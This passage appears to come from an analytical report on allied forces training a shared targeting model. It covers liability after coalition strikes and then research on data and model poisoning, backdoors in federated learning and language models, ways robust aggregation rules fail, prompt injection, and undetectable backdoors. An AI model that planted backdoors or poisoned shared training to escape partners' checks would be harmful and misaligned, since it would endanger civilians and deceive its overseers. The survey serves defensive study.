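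The British ministry had a copy of the cockpit recording, but Hull's family was told that none existed. According to Press Gazette's *Coroner agrees not to show Sun video at inquest*, the coroner, Andrew Walker, received it only after the inquest had opened in early 2007. The ministry would not let it be shown at the hearing, so Walker adjourned, and The Sun then published the recording.

The New York Sun's *Pentagon Refuses Further Discipline in 'Friendly Fire' Flap* reports that Washington then agreed to hand over the evidence officially, on condition that only the family and the coroner saw it. Walker reluctantly agreed not to play the video in open court, although it was publicly available on a newspaper's website.

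In March 2007 the coroner, Walker, ruled the killing unlawful. He thought the pilots should have flown lower to identify the convoy before opening fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldier's death under U.S. fire called criminal*. He also said the full facts had still not come out. The foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, explained that British coroners could not compel American personnel to attend or release information, according to Politics.co.uk's *Matty Hull killed "unlawfully"*. The ministry apologised for how it had handled the video, and the pilots faced no further discipline.

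The British government had the recording but did not consider itself free to use it. A shared model could easily create the same problem. A might have C's update on its own server and still need C's permission to show it to a judge. A should ask for that permission before the first training round, when no one yet knows whose mistake the update will reveal. For example, a clause could allow any partner to give updates, test results and label records to its own courts and official inquiries, in closed session if necessary.

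### Kunduz: a German order and American bombs

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a riverbed near Kunduz. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base there, feared an attack and asked for air support. Klein's team told the crews of two American F-15s that troops were in contact with the enemy, although no German soldiers were near the tankers. An informant had said that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. The American crews suggested flying low first to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused and ordered them to bomb. The bombs fell in the early hours of 4 September and killed scores of people, many of them villagers who had come for free fuel.

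Klein's position was closer to A's than to C's, because he decided to attack. But the American crews had to rely on what an ally told them about people they could see only as dots on an infrared screen. Their evidence reached German investigators and courts, and judges in Bonn watched the aircraft's video when relatives of the dead sued Germany.

The relatives lost their case in 2016, when Germany's highest civil court ruled that the law on compensation for officials' misconduct does not cover the army's combat operations abroad. The court also found that Klein had breached no duty. Federal prosecutors had closed their criminal investigation in April 2010 because they accepted that Klein believed the people at the tankers were insurgents. Before the ruling, Germany had paid 5,000 dollars to each of about 90 families, without accepting liability.

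Abdul Hanan, a farmer who lost two sons, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. He complained about Germany's investigation of the strike, so the judges did not have to decide whether the strike itself was lawful. The judges found unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the court's press release, which the journal Blätter reprinted as *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021).

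Hanan established that Germany had to investigate properly, even though NATO commanded the operation. The headnote of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) records that Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its soldiers and that the Afghan authorities could not legally open a case. The ECCHR, a campaign group that works on such cases, therefore calls the ruling significant for military operations abroad, despite the result, in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021).

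The same practical reasoning applies to C's labellers, because C's police can question them and A's cannot. But a European court probably would not extend the duty to investigate from an officer who ordered a bombing to an office that labelled photographs months earlier.

### Suing a whole coalition

Hanan could identify the officer and the state behind the order, but Saddam Hussein tried to sue without identifying either. After American forces captured him, the former Iraqi president applied to the European Court of Human Rights against 21 European states, including Britain, Italy, Poland and Turkey. He argued that they were all responsible for his arrest, detention and handover for trial because they belonged to the coalition in Iraq.

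The court declared the application inadmissible in March 2006. Hussein had not shown what any of the 21 states had done, or how they had divided the work with the United States. American forces had carried out the arrest, controlled the area and held overall command, and membership of the coalition was not enough to connect the other states to the arrest.

If the people in the ambulance sued "the partners in the shared model", they could get the same answer. Their case would be better than Hussein's in one respect, because C did contribute to the model that misidentified them, and a record of the training rounds would prove it. The partners therefore have a reason to keep poor records, since documenting who sent what makes it easier to connect each of them to the harm. A claimant would still have to show that C had broken an obligation.

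### Hawija: Dutch bombs and American intelligence

Of the four incidents, the Dutch strike on Hawija, in northern Iraq, is the most like the ambulance case. On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses where the Islamic State group was building car bombs. The planners had calculated that no civilians would die, but the warehouses held far more explosives than they knew. When those explosives detonated, the blast flattened the surrounding industrial area, wrecked part of a residential district and killed at least 70 civilians.

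The government set up an inquiry under a former minister, Winnie Sorgdrager. It reported in January 2025 and published an addendum a year later (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). Its main conclusion was that the intelligence services had missed the explosives. It also found that the Dutch and the Americans should both have known that people lived in the industrial area, and that the responsible American commander had knowingly taken a risk.

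The Dutch red card holder at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar had no intelligence analyst or lawyer on hand. The United States shared its underlying intelligence only with its Five Eyes partners, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In October 2014, a Dutch officer in Qatar wrote that the Dutch had to trust the estimate of civilian harm for one strike because they were not allowed to see the calculation.

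The Dutch used the control they had by moving the Hawija strike from nine in the evening to midnight, when fewer people would be about, and the commission considered this careful. But the later hour could give little protection from explosives that nobody had told them about. A would be in the same position if C sent it an update with an excellent test score but would not let it see the test.

The Sorgdrager commission's findings also indicate what independent checking requires. In autumn 2014 the Dutch military intelligence service warned that officers in Qatar could not properly assess American intelligence. The service estimated that a stronger position would take dozens of extra full-time posts, several million euros and nine months to a year to find the right people. The plan did not fit within the troop numbers the government had already given parliament. Dutch intelligence staff began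 working on targets at the headquarters only in mid-2016, a year after Hawija.

The Netherlands chose to rely on the ally with more data, even though it is not a small or careless military power and knew about the problem in advance. Many partners in a joint model would probably do the same.

### What the Dutch learned afterwards

The American investigation into the strike was ready on 25 September 2015, but the Dutch ministry did not receive it until 22 January 2016, after long pressing the Americans for it. According to the peace organisation PAX, the Netherlands apparently never had the full, uncensored version. Dutch prosecutors heard about the possible civilian deaths only eight months after the strike, and the public did not learn until 2019 that the aircraft had been Dutch.

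The ministry was also slow to produce its own evidence. On the morning after the attack, a Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. The commission repeatedly asked for this footage, and in November 2022 the ministry replied that someone had overwritten it the next day because it showed nothing new. The footage turned up at an air base in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report. Until then, the ministry had shown the commission only an edited film of 2 minutes and 17 seconds, made by the military for publicity, which left out the damage to the residential districts.

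The commission concluded that officials and soldiers had obstructed its search for the truth. But a second inquiry, under Harm Brouwer, found misunderstandings, staff changes and bad archiving, and no sign that anyone had hidden the footage on purpose, according to the defence minister's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, 2026). Brouwer also noted that the Americans had better pictures from a drone.

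Brouwer's explanation is plausible and should worry anyone planning a joint model. The ministry could not find a video, which is a single file with an obvious subject. After the ambulance strike, an investigator might ask C, perhaps years later, for the images, label instructions and intermediate versions behind one of many training rounds, and those would probably be harder to find.

### Responsible but not liable

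In 2020 the Dutch defence minister described the Netherlands as "responsible but not liable" for Hawija, according to Dutch News' *Dutch set up independent inquiry into 2015 Hawija bombing* (2020). The government has kept to this position. It has apologised and paid for public projects, but because it considers the strike lawful, it has not compensated individual victims. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that parliament obtained a 4-million-euro scheme for the region, and questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, refer to a further 10 million for the community.

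Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reports that Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, apologised in person in January 2026 for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". Much of that intelligence was American, but the Netherlands, whose aircraft dropped the bombs, made the apology and provided these funds, even though its own inquiry traced the deaths to information that it could not check.

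In June 2026 parliament asked the government to look into modest payments to individuals whose losses were well documented. In a memo of 13 July, officials at the Ministerie van Defensie advised the minister not to take this further, mainly because the strike had been lawful. They also feared that voluntary payments would create expectations after future lawful strikes, and wrote that ten years later it was almost impossible to establish who had suffered which losses. The last argument is weaker because the ministry kept its role secret for four of those years.

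The government handled a smaller strike differently. In March 2016 Dutch aircraft, again acting on American intelligence, hit a building at the University of Mosul and killed seven civilians. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the ministry acknowledged this in 2026, apologised and offered payments to the next of kin. A government can therefore choose to pay individuals even when an ally supplied the intelligence.

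Survivors of Hawija have sued the Dutch state, and the case was still pending in July 2026. According to PAX, the court suggested in an interim ruling after an October 2023 hearing that the state release the documents behind the strike. Those documents matter because the state lost an earlier case in the same court, Rechtbank Den Haag (2022), when its logs did not show why a target was military. That case concerned the 2007 Dutch bombing of a walled farmstead near Chora, Afghanistan, and the state later compensated the claimants.

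If the court treats Hawija in the same way, the Netherlands may have to justify a target with intelligence that belongs to the United States. State A could face the same difficulty over the ambulance. It would need to show that its crew had reason to trust the model, and part of the evidence would be in C's files. If C refused to open them, it might protect its own secrets but leave A less able to defend itself.

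The Dutch ministry plans to ask its regular military partners for letters of intent before a coalition forms, on matters such as how they report civilian casualties. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) considers this a major step forward. A letter of intent isn't binding, but it would at least make the partners discuss who receives an investigation report, and when. Militaries that train a model together could add a line on who is told when a training label is found to be wrong.

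### When nobody can tell whose forces did it

Allies can also agree in advance on how to divide a bill. The NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951, a treaty about troops stationed in another member's territory, contains a formula for this. If visiting troops on duty damage somebody's property, the owner claims from the host state. The host pays under its own law, as if its own army had done the damage, and then sends the troops' home state a proposal for sharing the cost. If that state does not reply within two months, its silence counts as acceptance.

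Article VIII(5)(e) sets how states share the cost of compensation. Its third rule covers damage caused by the members' armed services where "it is not possible to attribute it specifically to one or more" of them. The states concerned then pay equal shares, except that the host pays half as much as each of the others if its own forces were not among those that caused the damage.

Suppose forces from A and C are training in B when a vehicle from one of them destroys a barn, and nobody can establish whose vehicle it was. B pays the farmer 1,000,000 euros. If s is a full share, then

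```
s + s + s/2 = 1,000,000
          s =   400,000
```

so A and C each pay 400,000 euros and B pays 200,000. The other rules give these results for the same barn:

| Who caused the damage | A pays | C pays | B, the host, pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's forces alone | 0 | 750,000 | 250,000 |
| A's and C's forces together | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| A's or C's forces, but nobody can tell which | 400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
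| The forces of all three | 333,333 | 333,333 | 333,333 |

The formula's great advantage is that the farmer gets the money without having to investigate two foreign armies, and the allies avoid an argument. But it also rewards silence. If C's commander knows that the vehicle was C's, C saves 350,000 euros as long as nobody else finds out, and A pays 400,000 for something it did not do. Even B saves 50,000 by not investigating thoroughly. This hardly matters for a barn, because allies who train together every year have more to lose than the barn is worth. With a shared model, nobody may ever find out which contribution did the damage, so the uncertain case could become the normal one.

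The formula would also need changes to suit joint training. It covers acts by military personnel on duty in another member's territory and by the civilians who accompany them, but C's labellers work in C. If their labels caused A's drone to crash into the barn, A would probably count as the only responsible visiting state and would pay 750,000 euros, while B would pay the rest and C would owe nothing.

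The agreement would not cover the ambulance strike either, because under Article XV these claims rules do not apply to war damage when the members are fighting under the North Atlantic Treaty. It also generally covers only the members' home territories, so it would not have helped the victims in Kunduz or Hawija. Under separate rules for claims between allies, each member gives up its claims against the others for the death or injury of its own service personnel on duty.

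### The F-35 partners' terms

Nine states, led by the United States, signed a memorandum in 2006 and 2007 on producing, maintaining and improving the F-35 fighter. It belongs to a group of American project agreements with similar claims clauses. Under these clauses, the partners waive most claims against one another for injuries to their staff and damage to their property. The most suitable partner handles any claim from an outsider, and all the partners share the cost in proportion to their financial contributions. But if the harm results from one partner's recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, that partner pays alone.

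Suppose A, B and C adopted these terms and split their costs in proportion to their images. A claim of 1,000,000 euros would cost A 600,000, B 300,000 and C 100,000. This looks fairer than equal shares, since A uses the model most. But if C's labelling was grossly negligent, C would owe the full million.

The exception gives C a good reason to check its labels before training, but after an accident it gives C an equally good reason to withhold records showing how carelessly it checked them. A training agreement could address this by presuming gross negligence whenever a partner cannot produce its labelling records within, say, 30 days.

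Clauses of this type cover work done for the project, such as a test flight or a visit to a partner's factory. If one partner bombs the wrong building in its own war, the others do not share the cost. A training agreement that copied the clause unchanged would cover an accident during joint testing of the model, but probably not A's strike.

Courts have also calculated a state's share of liability from the victims' chance of survival. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10 percent of the losses suffered by the relatives of about 350 men whom Bosnian Serb forces murdered after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995. Dutch troops had let the men leave the peacekeepers' compound, and the court estimated that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of survival if they had been able to stay.

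This method doesn't transfer easily to a model. The faulty version mistakes 30 percent of ambulances for trucks. If correct labels would have cut this to 1 percent, they would have prevented about 97 percent of such mistakes (29 out of 30). But A could also have tested the model on just five ambulance pictures and rejected it after any error, which would have prevented the strike about 83 percent of the time. The two percentages add up to 180 because either state could have prevented the same strike. They might help to show that each state's conduct mattered, but the states can't use them to divide the bill.

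### Crypto AG and trust between allies

In all these incidents, the allies made mistakes or were slow to admit them, but none deliberately tampered with another ally's equipment. Friendly states do sometimes tamper with what they give each other, though partners might assume otherwise from these cases.

For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments in more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Most customers received machines with weakened encryption, which let the two services read their messages. The BND left the arrangement in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018.

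The customers included Greece, Italy and Turkey, all NATO members, and Spain, which joined NATO in 1982. According to the Washington Post, the West Germans were taken aback by how willing the Americans were to spy on allies. Britain, a close ally, was among the few countries that knew about the operation or received intelligence from it.

The rigged machines worked as their buyers expected. A message typed into one in Ankara came out correctly on another in an embassy abroad, and the encrypted text looked random. Ordinary acceptance tests could not reveal the weakness, because it helped only someone who knew the design. Some customers did become suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages, but a company representative persuaded it to keep the machines.

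A can't judge from one operation how likely C is to cheat. That operation also involved espionage, which gives a country a much stronger motive to deceive an ally than sabotage does. A partner that made an ally's drones hit ambulances would damage its own coalition and could expect a furious response if caught, whereas one that wanted information would make sure the model worked well. C might study the others' updates to learn what A and B had photographed, or train the model to overlook one type of vehicle that C was secretly supplying to somebody else.

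A and B could run their ambulance tests after every round and find nothing wrong with either scheme. They could catch the second scheme only by testing the model on the vehicle that C wanted to hide, and they would have no particular reason to choose that vehicle.

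## Experiments with corrupted contributions

The evidence on what a bad contribution can do to a shared model comes from laboratories, because no public record shows how often an ally's contribution has damaged one. Since 2017, computer scientists have run joint training experiments in which they deliberately corrupt some of the contributions. They usually simulate the participants on their own computers and train the models on public photographs or text.

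### An honest error, a cheating ally or an intruder

C's 600 wrong labels could come from an honest error, an order by C's government, or an outsider, such as an enemy intelligence service that has broken into C's network. The aggregator might receive the same numbers in all three cases. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that sabotage meant to lower a model's accuracy and an arbitrary system failure look the same to anyone trying to detect them. Engineers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything at all, whatever the reason.

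The culprits differ in what they can reach. A careless labeller changes only the data, as does an intruder who gets no further than C's image store. This is called data poisoning. C's government also controls the training computer, so it could send an update that no set of images would produce, which is called model poisoning. An intruder who got deep enough into C's network could do the same without C knowing.

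In the most innocent kind of fault, a participant drops out because of a bad connection or a wrong setting. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker and Bermbach, 2025) studied this in small groups of organisations. When the organisations' data differed greatly, the evaluation made the damaged model look better than it was. For example, if C has the only pictures of snow and drops out, A and B may test the model on their own pictures and see nothing wrong.

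### One participant in one round

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger; otherwise the model works normally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant can plant a backdoor in a jointly trained model.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" describes an experiment in which 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object were divided among 100 simulated participants, ten of whom took part in each round. A dishonest participant wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. These features were already in the photographs, so nobody had to alter a picture to trigger the error.

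One dishonest participant in one round was enough to make the model misclassify almost all test pictures containing the trigger, without reducing its accuracy on other pictures. A second experiment, on text from about 83,000 Reddit users, gave a similar result. The backdoors faded as honest participants went on training, some much faster than others. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, perhaps because other participants had pictures that resembled green cars, so their training overwrote that backdoor.

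Attacks were much more effective when the attacker had access to the training computer. A participant who could only corrupt data failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. In repeated attacks on the photograph model, controlling the training of 1 percent of participants worked as well as corrupting the data of 20 percent. For the alliance, this means that an intruder in C's labelling office is much less dangerous than one on C's training server.

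Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the near-perfect success rate on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three photographs per backdoor, so it doesn't show that the model would misread every striped car. But an attacker trying to hide one particular type of vehicle would not need the backdoor to work that broadly.

### Rules that replace the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single bad participant can give any weighted average of the contributions whatever value it chooses. The aggregator can instead use one of several rules that researchers have proposed, which are harder to manipulate.

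The median is the simplest rule. For each parameter, the aggregator sorts the partners' values and takes the middle one. For a trimmed mean, it removes an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines both rules and proves limits on their errors, assuming all participants draw data from the same source. With three partners, removing one value at each end leaves only the middle one, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

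Clipping keeps the average but first shrinks any update that is larger than a set limit.

Krum picks one partner's whole update and discards the others. (It takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) If there are n participants and up to f of them may be bad, each update i gets a score:

```
s(i) = sum of squared distances from update i
       to its (n − f − 2) nearest neighbours
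```

The update with the lowest score wins, and if several tie, the participant with the lowest identification number does.

The table applies these rules to three cases. In the first, C's mislabelled ambulances push the parameter down by 1.0, as in the original example. In the second, which concerns the same parameter, C's labels are correct. The third concerns a different parameter, which helps the model recognise vehicles in snow, and only C has pictures of snow. The clipping limit is 0.2, and A is participant number one.

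| Rule | C is wrong: +0.2, +0.1, −1.0 | C is right: +0.2, +0.1, +0.15 | C is right and unusual: 0, 0, +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | +0.05 | +0.165 | +0.10 |
| Median or trimmed mean | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Clipping, then weighted average | +0.13 | +0.165 | +0.02 |
| Krum, with f = 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |

When C's contribution is wrong, using the median recovers a little under half of the performance that averaging loses. But the median also discards everything C's contribution contains about snow, while clipping keeps a little of it.

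The median also gives each state one vote, so A's 60,000 images count for no more than C's 10,000, and A might object to that. Weighting the votes by number of images would be worse, because A holds 60 percent of the images and its value would always be the median. Contributions from B and C would then have no effect on the model, and nothing would protect B and C from a mistake by A.

### Why Krum does not cover three states

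Krum's result in the table looks good only by accident. With three states and one possibly bad, n − f − 2 is zero, so Krum compares each update with no neighbours and all three score zero. The tie goes to participant number one. If that were C, the aggregator would adopt its −1.0.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works if the honest updates do not scatter too widely and

```
n > 2f + 2
```

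The proof covers only alliances with at least five members if one partner is bad, and at least seven if two are. AUKUS has three members, so the proof doesn't cover it in either case.

Krum works as intended with five states. Suppose E and F join and send +0.15 and +0.12, so that each update now has two neighbours. F's score is 0.02² + 0.03² = 0.0013, the lowest of the five, and C's is about 2.46. Krum adopts F's update, but it also discards the honest updates from A, B and E for that round.

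Later researchers relaxed the condition. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a version of Krum that ignores one fewer neighbour and needs only f < n/2, which three states with one bad partner satisfy. For a version of this kind, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a limit on the error: the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest partners' mean is at most

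```
6 × (n − f) / (n − 2f)  ×  (the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean)
```

For three states the multiplier is 12. A and B sent +0.2 and +0.1, so their mean is +0.15 and their average squared distance from it is 0.0025. The squared error can then be up to 0.03, which is an error of about 0.17. The result must therefore lie between −0.02 and +0.32, so a small step in the wrong direction is still possible. The range widens as the honest contributions from A and B differ more.

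Even where such a guarantee holds, it covers only what was proved. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor more effective. Fang and colleagues (2020) and others have since designed attacks that get past the robust rules.

### When honest partners differ

A situation like the snow column's also arises in published experiments. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained models to read handwritten digits with 20 participants, all honest. Some digits were much rarer than others.

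| Rule | Accuracy when participants had similar data | Accuracy when their data differed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Median | 97.72% | 80.36% |

They explain that the losses in the right-hand column correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. Ambulances make up 1 percent of the alliance's images, so a model could fail to learn them in the same way. If the alliance adopted the median as a precaution against C, its model could be bad at recognising ambulances even if C's labels were correct.

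When a fifth of the participants were hostile and the data differed between participants, the robust rules did worse than averaging, which offers no protection. Averaging reached 92.73 percent, the median 64.27 percent and Krum 37.33 percent. A more refined form of clipping did much better than the median and Krum, at 91.53 percent.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the aggregator puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble each other more than the original updates did, but one bad update spoils a whole group. The group size is therefore limited to the largest share of bad participants the rule can tolerate, divided by the share the alliance expects, rounded down. If three states use the median and expect one of them to be bad, that is just under one half divided by one third, or just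 under 1.5. This rounds down to groups of one, which means no bucketing.

Of these rules, clipping looks most suitable for a small alliance because every partner still contributes and none can contribute too much at once. It would not stop a partner from making harmful contributions within the limit in every round.

### Millions of phones and three governments

Many researchers think this literature exaggerates the danger. Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts and Google, argue that attacks look strong because experimenters assume far too many attackers. Some studies let the adversary control 25 percent of participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, the adversary would have to control 250 million phones.

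They consider it realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data of 0.1 percent of participants, or to take over the training on 0.01 percent. With 1,000 simulated participants and the same photographs that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, accuracy without an attack was 86.6 percent. Under plain averaging, attacks at those levels reduced it to 85.1 and 82.9 percent respectively. With clipping or another robust rule, accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point.

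*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with newer attacks on images, text and tables. Under practical conditions, the attacks became unstable and worked on some datasets but not on others. One reason is that a server with many phones picks a few at random for each round. If it picks 10 of 100, an attacker must control 71 phones to be 99 percent certain of getting at least four into a round. The chance that the server picks a particular phone five rounds in a row is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

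Neither point applies to an alliance of three states, where one bad state is 33 percent of the participants, more than the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues call unrealistic. That state also takes part in every round, so it is certain to be present for five in a row.

Besides phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations, such as banks, whose customers supplied corrupted data. They found no effect, even under plain averaging. The military equivalent might be an enemy who gets C's drones to photograph decoys. The finding is reassuring for an alliance with 50 members, where honest data greatly outweighs corrupted data, but in the example C has only two partners to outweigh its data.

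They did not test what happens when an organisation corrupts its own update. They argued that this is unlikely, because contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain the software, and a hacker would risk prosecution. Some of this applies to defence ministries, which also risk damaging their alliances. But few governments expect to face prosecution for spying, and contracts did not stop Crypto AG from selling its customers rigged cipher machines. The argument is about motives, so it can't show what would happen if a state did cheat.

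The dispute also concerns only one type of attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which C's 600 labels would barely change. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences of the time. Their conclusion therefore applies to an outsider who wants to make a large shared model generally worse, and offers little reassurance to three states worried about one vehicle.

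An alliance that bought existing software might not get any of the robust rules. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, 11 of which have no stated protection against bad updates. They explain that most defences are complex, need a lot of computing or require extra infrastructure. The other three all offer Krum, whose original guarantee doesn't cover training with only three participants.

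### Four operators and a jet engine

The experiment that most closely resembles a small alliance comes from civil aviation. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) simulated four fleet operators that jointly train a model to predict when jet engines will fail. The sensor readings came from a public NASA simulation. Some operators had engines with one kind of fault, and others had engines with two.

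With four honest operators, plain averaging gave almost no improvement over each one training alone on its 50 engines, because their data differed too much. The best remedy was to give each operator its own final layer, which turns the output of the network's shared part into an answer. This closed about 70 percent of the gap between training alone and pooling all the data.

The researchers then planted a backdoor that hid a coming failure when the sensor readings showed a chosen pattern. It succeeded 94.9 percent of the time against plain averaging. Accuracy on normal readings did not measurably change, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have approved the model.

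When two of the four operators colluded, the median and the trimmed mean failed as completely as using no defence. Only Krum withstood the collusion, and it also cut the backdoor's success by a factor of about ten. This is surprising because Krum's original guarantee requires seven participants when two are bad, and five when one is. A rule can evidently work without its guarantee. However, the researchers had set Krum to expect one bad participant, so it compared each of the four updates with only one neighbour. With three participants, the same setting would leave no neighbours to compare.

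Separate final layers gave no protection on their own, because the corruption was in the shared part of the model. Fine-tuning a national version might therefore not protect B from C. Combining separate layers with Krum reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8 percent, with a small loss of accuracy. Mitra and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapted to Krum would probably still succeed.

### Language models

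Allies also want to share language models, for example to summarise intelligence reports. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), with teams from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a small contributor could do much harm to a model trained on billions of words.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. This backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the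 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what allies would do with a model a company has already trained. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

A partner's share of the data is therefore a poor measure of the harm it can do. The other partners' data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does nothing to correct the model's response to that trigger. Data share probably matters more for C's honest error, because the 400 correctly labelled ambulances counteract the 600 wrong ones, and more correct labels from A and B would help.

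Spot checks would not help much either. If C contributed a million documents and 250 were bad, a random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one of them with a probability of

```
1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000 ≈ 0.22
```

Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours, and they trained on pooled data instead of averaging updates. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not assess whether backdoors survive the safety training that companies normally add. Their result applies most directly to an alliance that shares its data. In federated learning, averaging could dilute the effect of C's 250 documents, though C could compensate by corrupting its update directly.

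In other cases, a reader could inspect every document and find nothing. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in a smaller open model, and that another group found it in a Google model.

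The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, partners could reduce the risk by choosing another method. Until researchers settle the question, an ally should be wary of training text or labels generated by another ally's model, even when they look harmless. However, these experiments do not show that a trait such as a preference for one side's version of a border incident would pass from one model to another, as a liking for cats did.

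The effect of backdoors on language models that several parties fine-tune together is underexplored, according to *FedGraph* (October 2026). In one of the year's more worrying results, *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a dishonest aggregation server can plant a backdoor in a shared question-answering model without seeing anyone's data. In the experiments, the model inserted advertisements into its answers but otherwise answered largely as before.

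The median, clipping and Krum do not protect against a corrupt aggregator, because the aggregator applies them. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable. If A runs the server, B and C have as much reason to check A as A has to check them. A little further training on a partner's own clean data gradually suppressed the backdoor, which gives B and C a partial remedy, but the partner would then be using a version that its allies had not tested.

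Only one of these papers, *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), is about allied armed forces. Lee, Park and colleagues, who work at South Korean universities and a defence research institute, warn that a partner might extract secrets from the shared model, use it without contributing real data, disrupt its reasoning or feed it false information. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a finished model reads, so much of the paper is about misuse after training.

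Lee and colleagues propose exercises in which some language models attack the shared model and others defend it while military experts watch, followed by continuous quality checks and a jointly written security policy. These are sensible ideas, but the team ran no experiments, so nobody can tell from the paper how often the attacks would succeed or whether the exercises would catch them.

### From public photographs to military sensors

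None of these experiments used radar, infrared or sonar data. The photographs of cars and birds were 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than a drone's pictures. The percentages therefore don't show how often a backdoor would work in A's drone.

The sensor could change the result in either direction. A painted stripe that is obvious in daylight may hardly show in a thermal image, so some triggers would stop working. But allies use different cameras, and their data may differ more than the simulated participants' did. The median and Krum would then reduce accuracy more, and an unusual update would be harder to judge. The jet engine study at least suggests that backdoors are not limited to photographs and text.

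The arithmetic from these experiments also applies to military alliances. Krum's original guarantee requires at least five participants if one may be bad, whatever the data, and one bad partner in an alliance of three is a third of the participants. A model can also score well on accuracy while containing a working backdoor. Experiments have found this with photographs, text and engine readings, and there is no obvious reason why sonar would be different.

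The partners could get better numbers by corrupting a copy of their own model. They could put 600 wrong ambulance labels into C's share of the data, train the copy under each rule, and check whether A's tests detect the corruption. They could then repeat the experiment with a trigger that only one partner knows. A success would show that the tests can catch that particular fault, but researchers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any such test.

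## Limits on what a partner can check

A partner can check a shared model by testing the finished version, looking for odd updates, or asking to see the data behind them. Researchers have found limits on all three. Tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor, an odd update may come from an honest ally with unusual data, and the methods that keep a partner's images secret can also hide its updates. Each limit depends on assumptions, some of which fit an alliance of three states better than others.

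### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that tells it how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The paper proves that a trainer can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test, meaning any test whose computing time grows only moderately with the size of the model.

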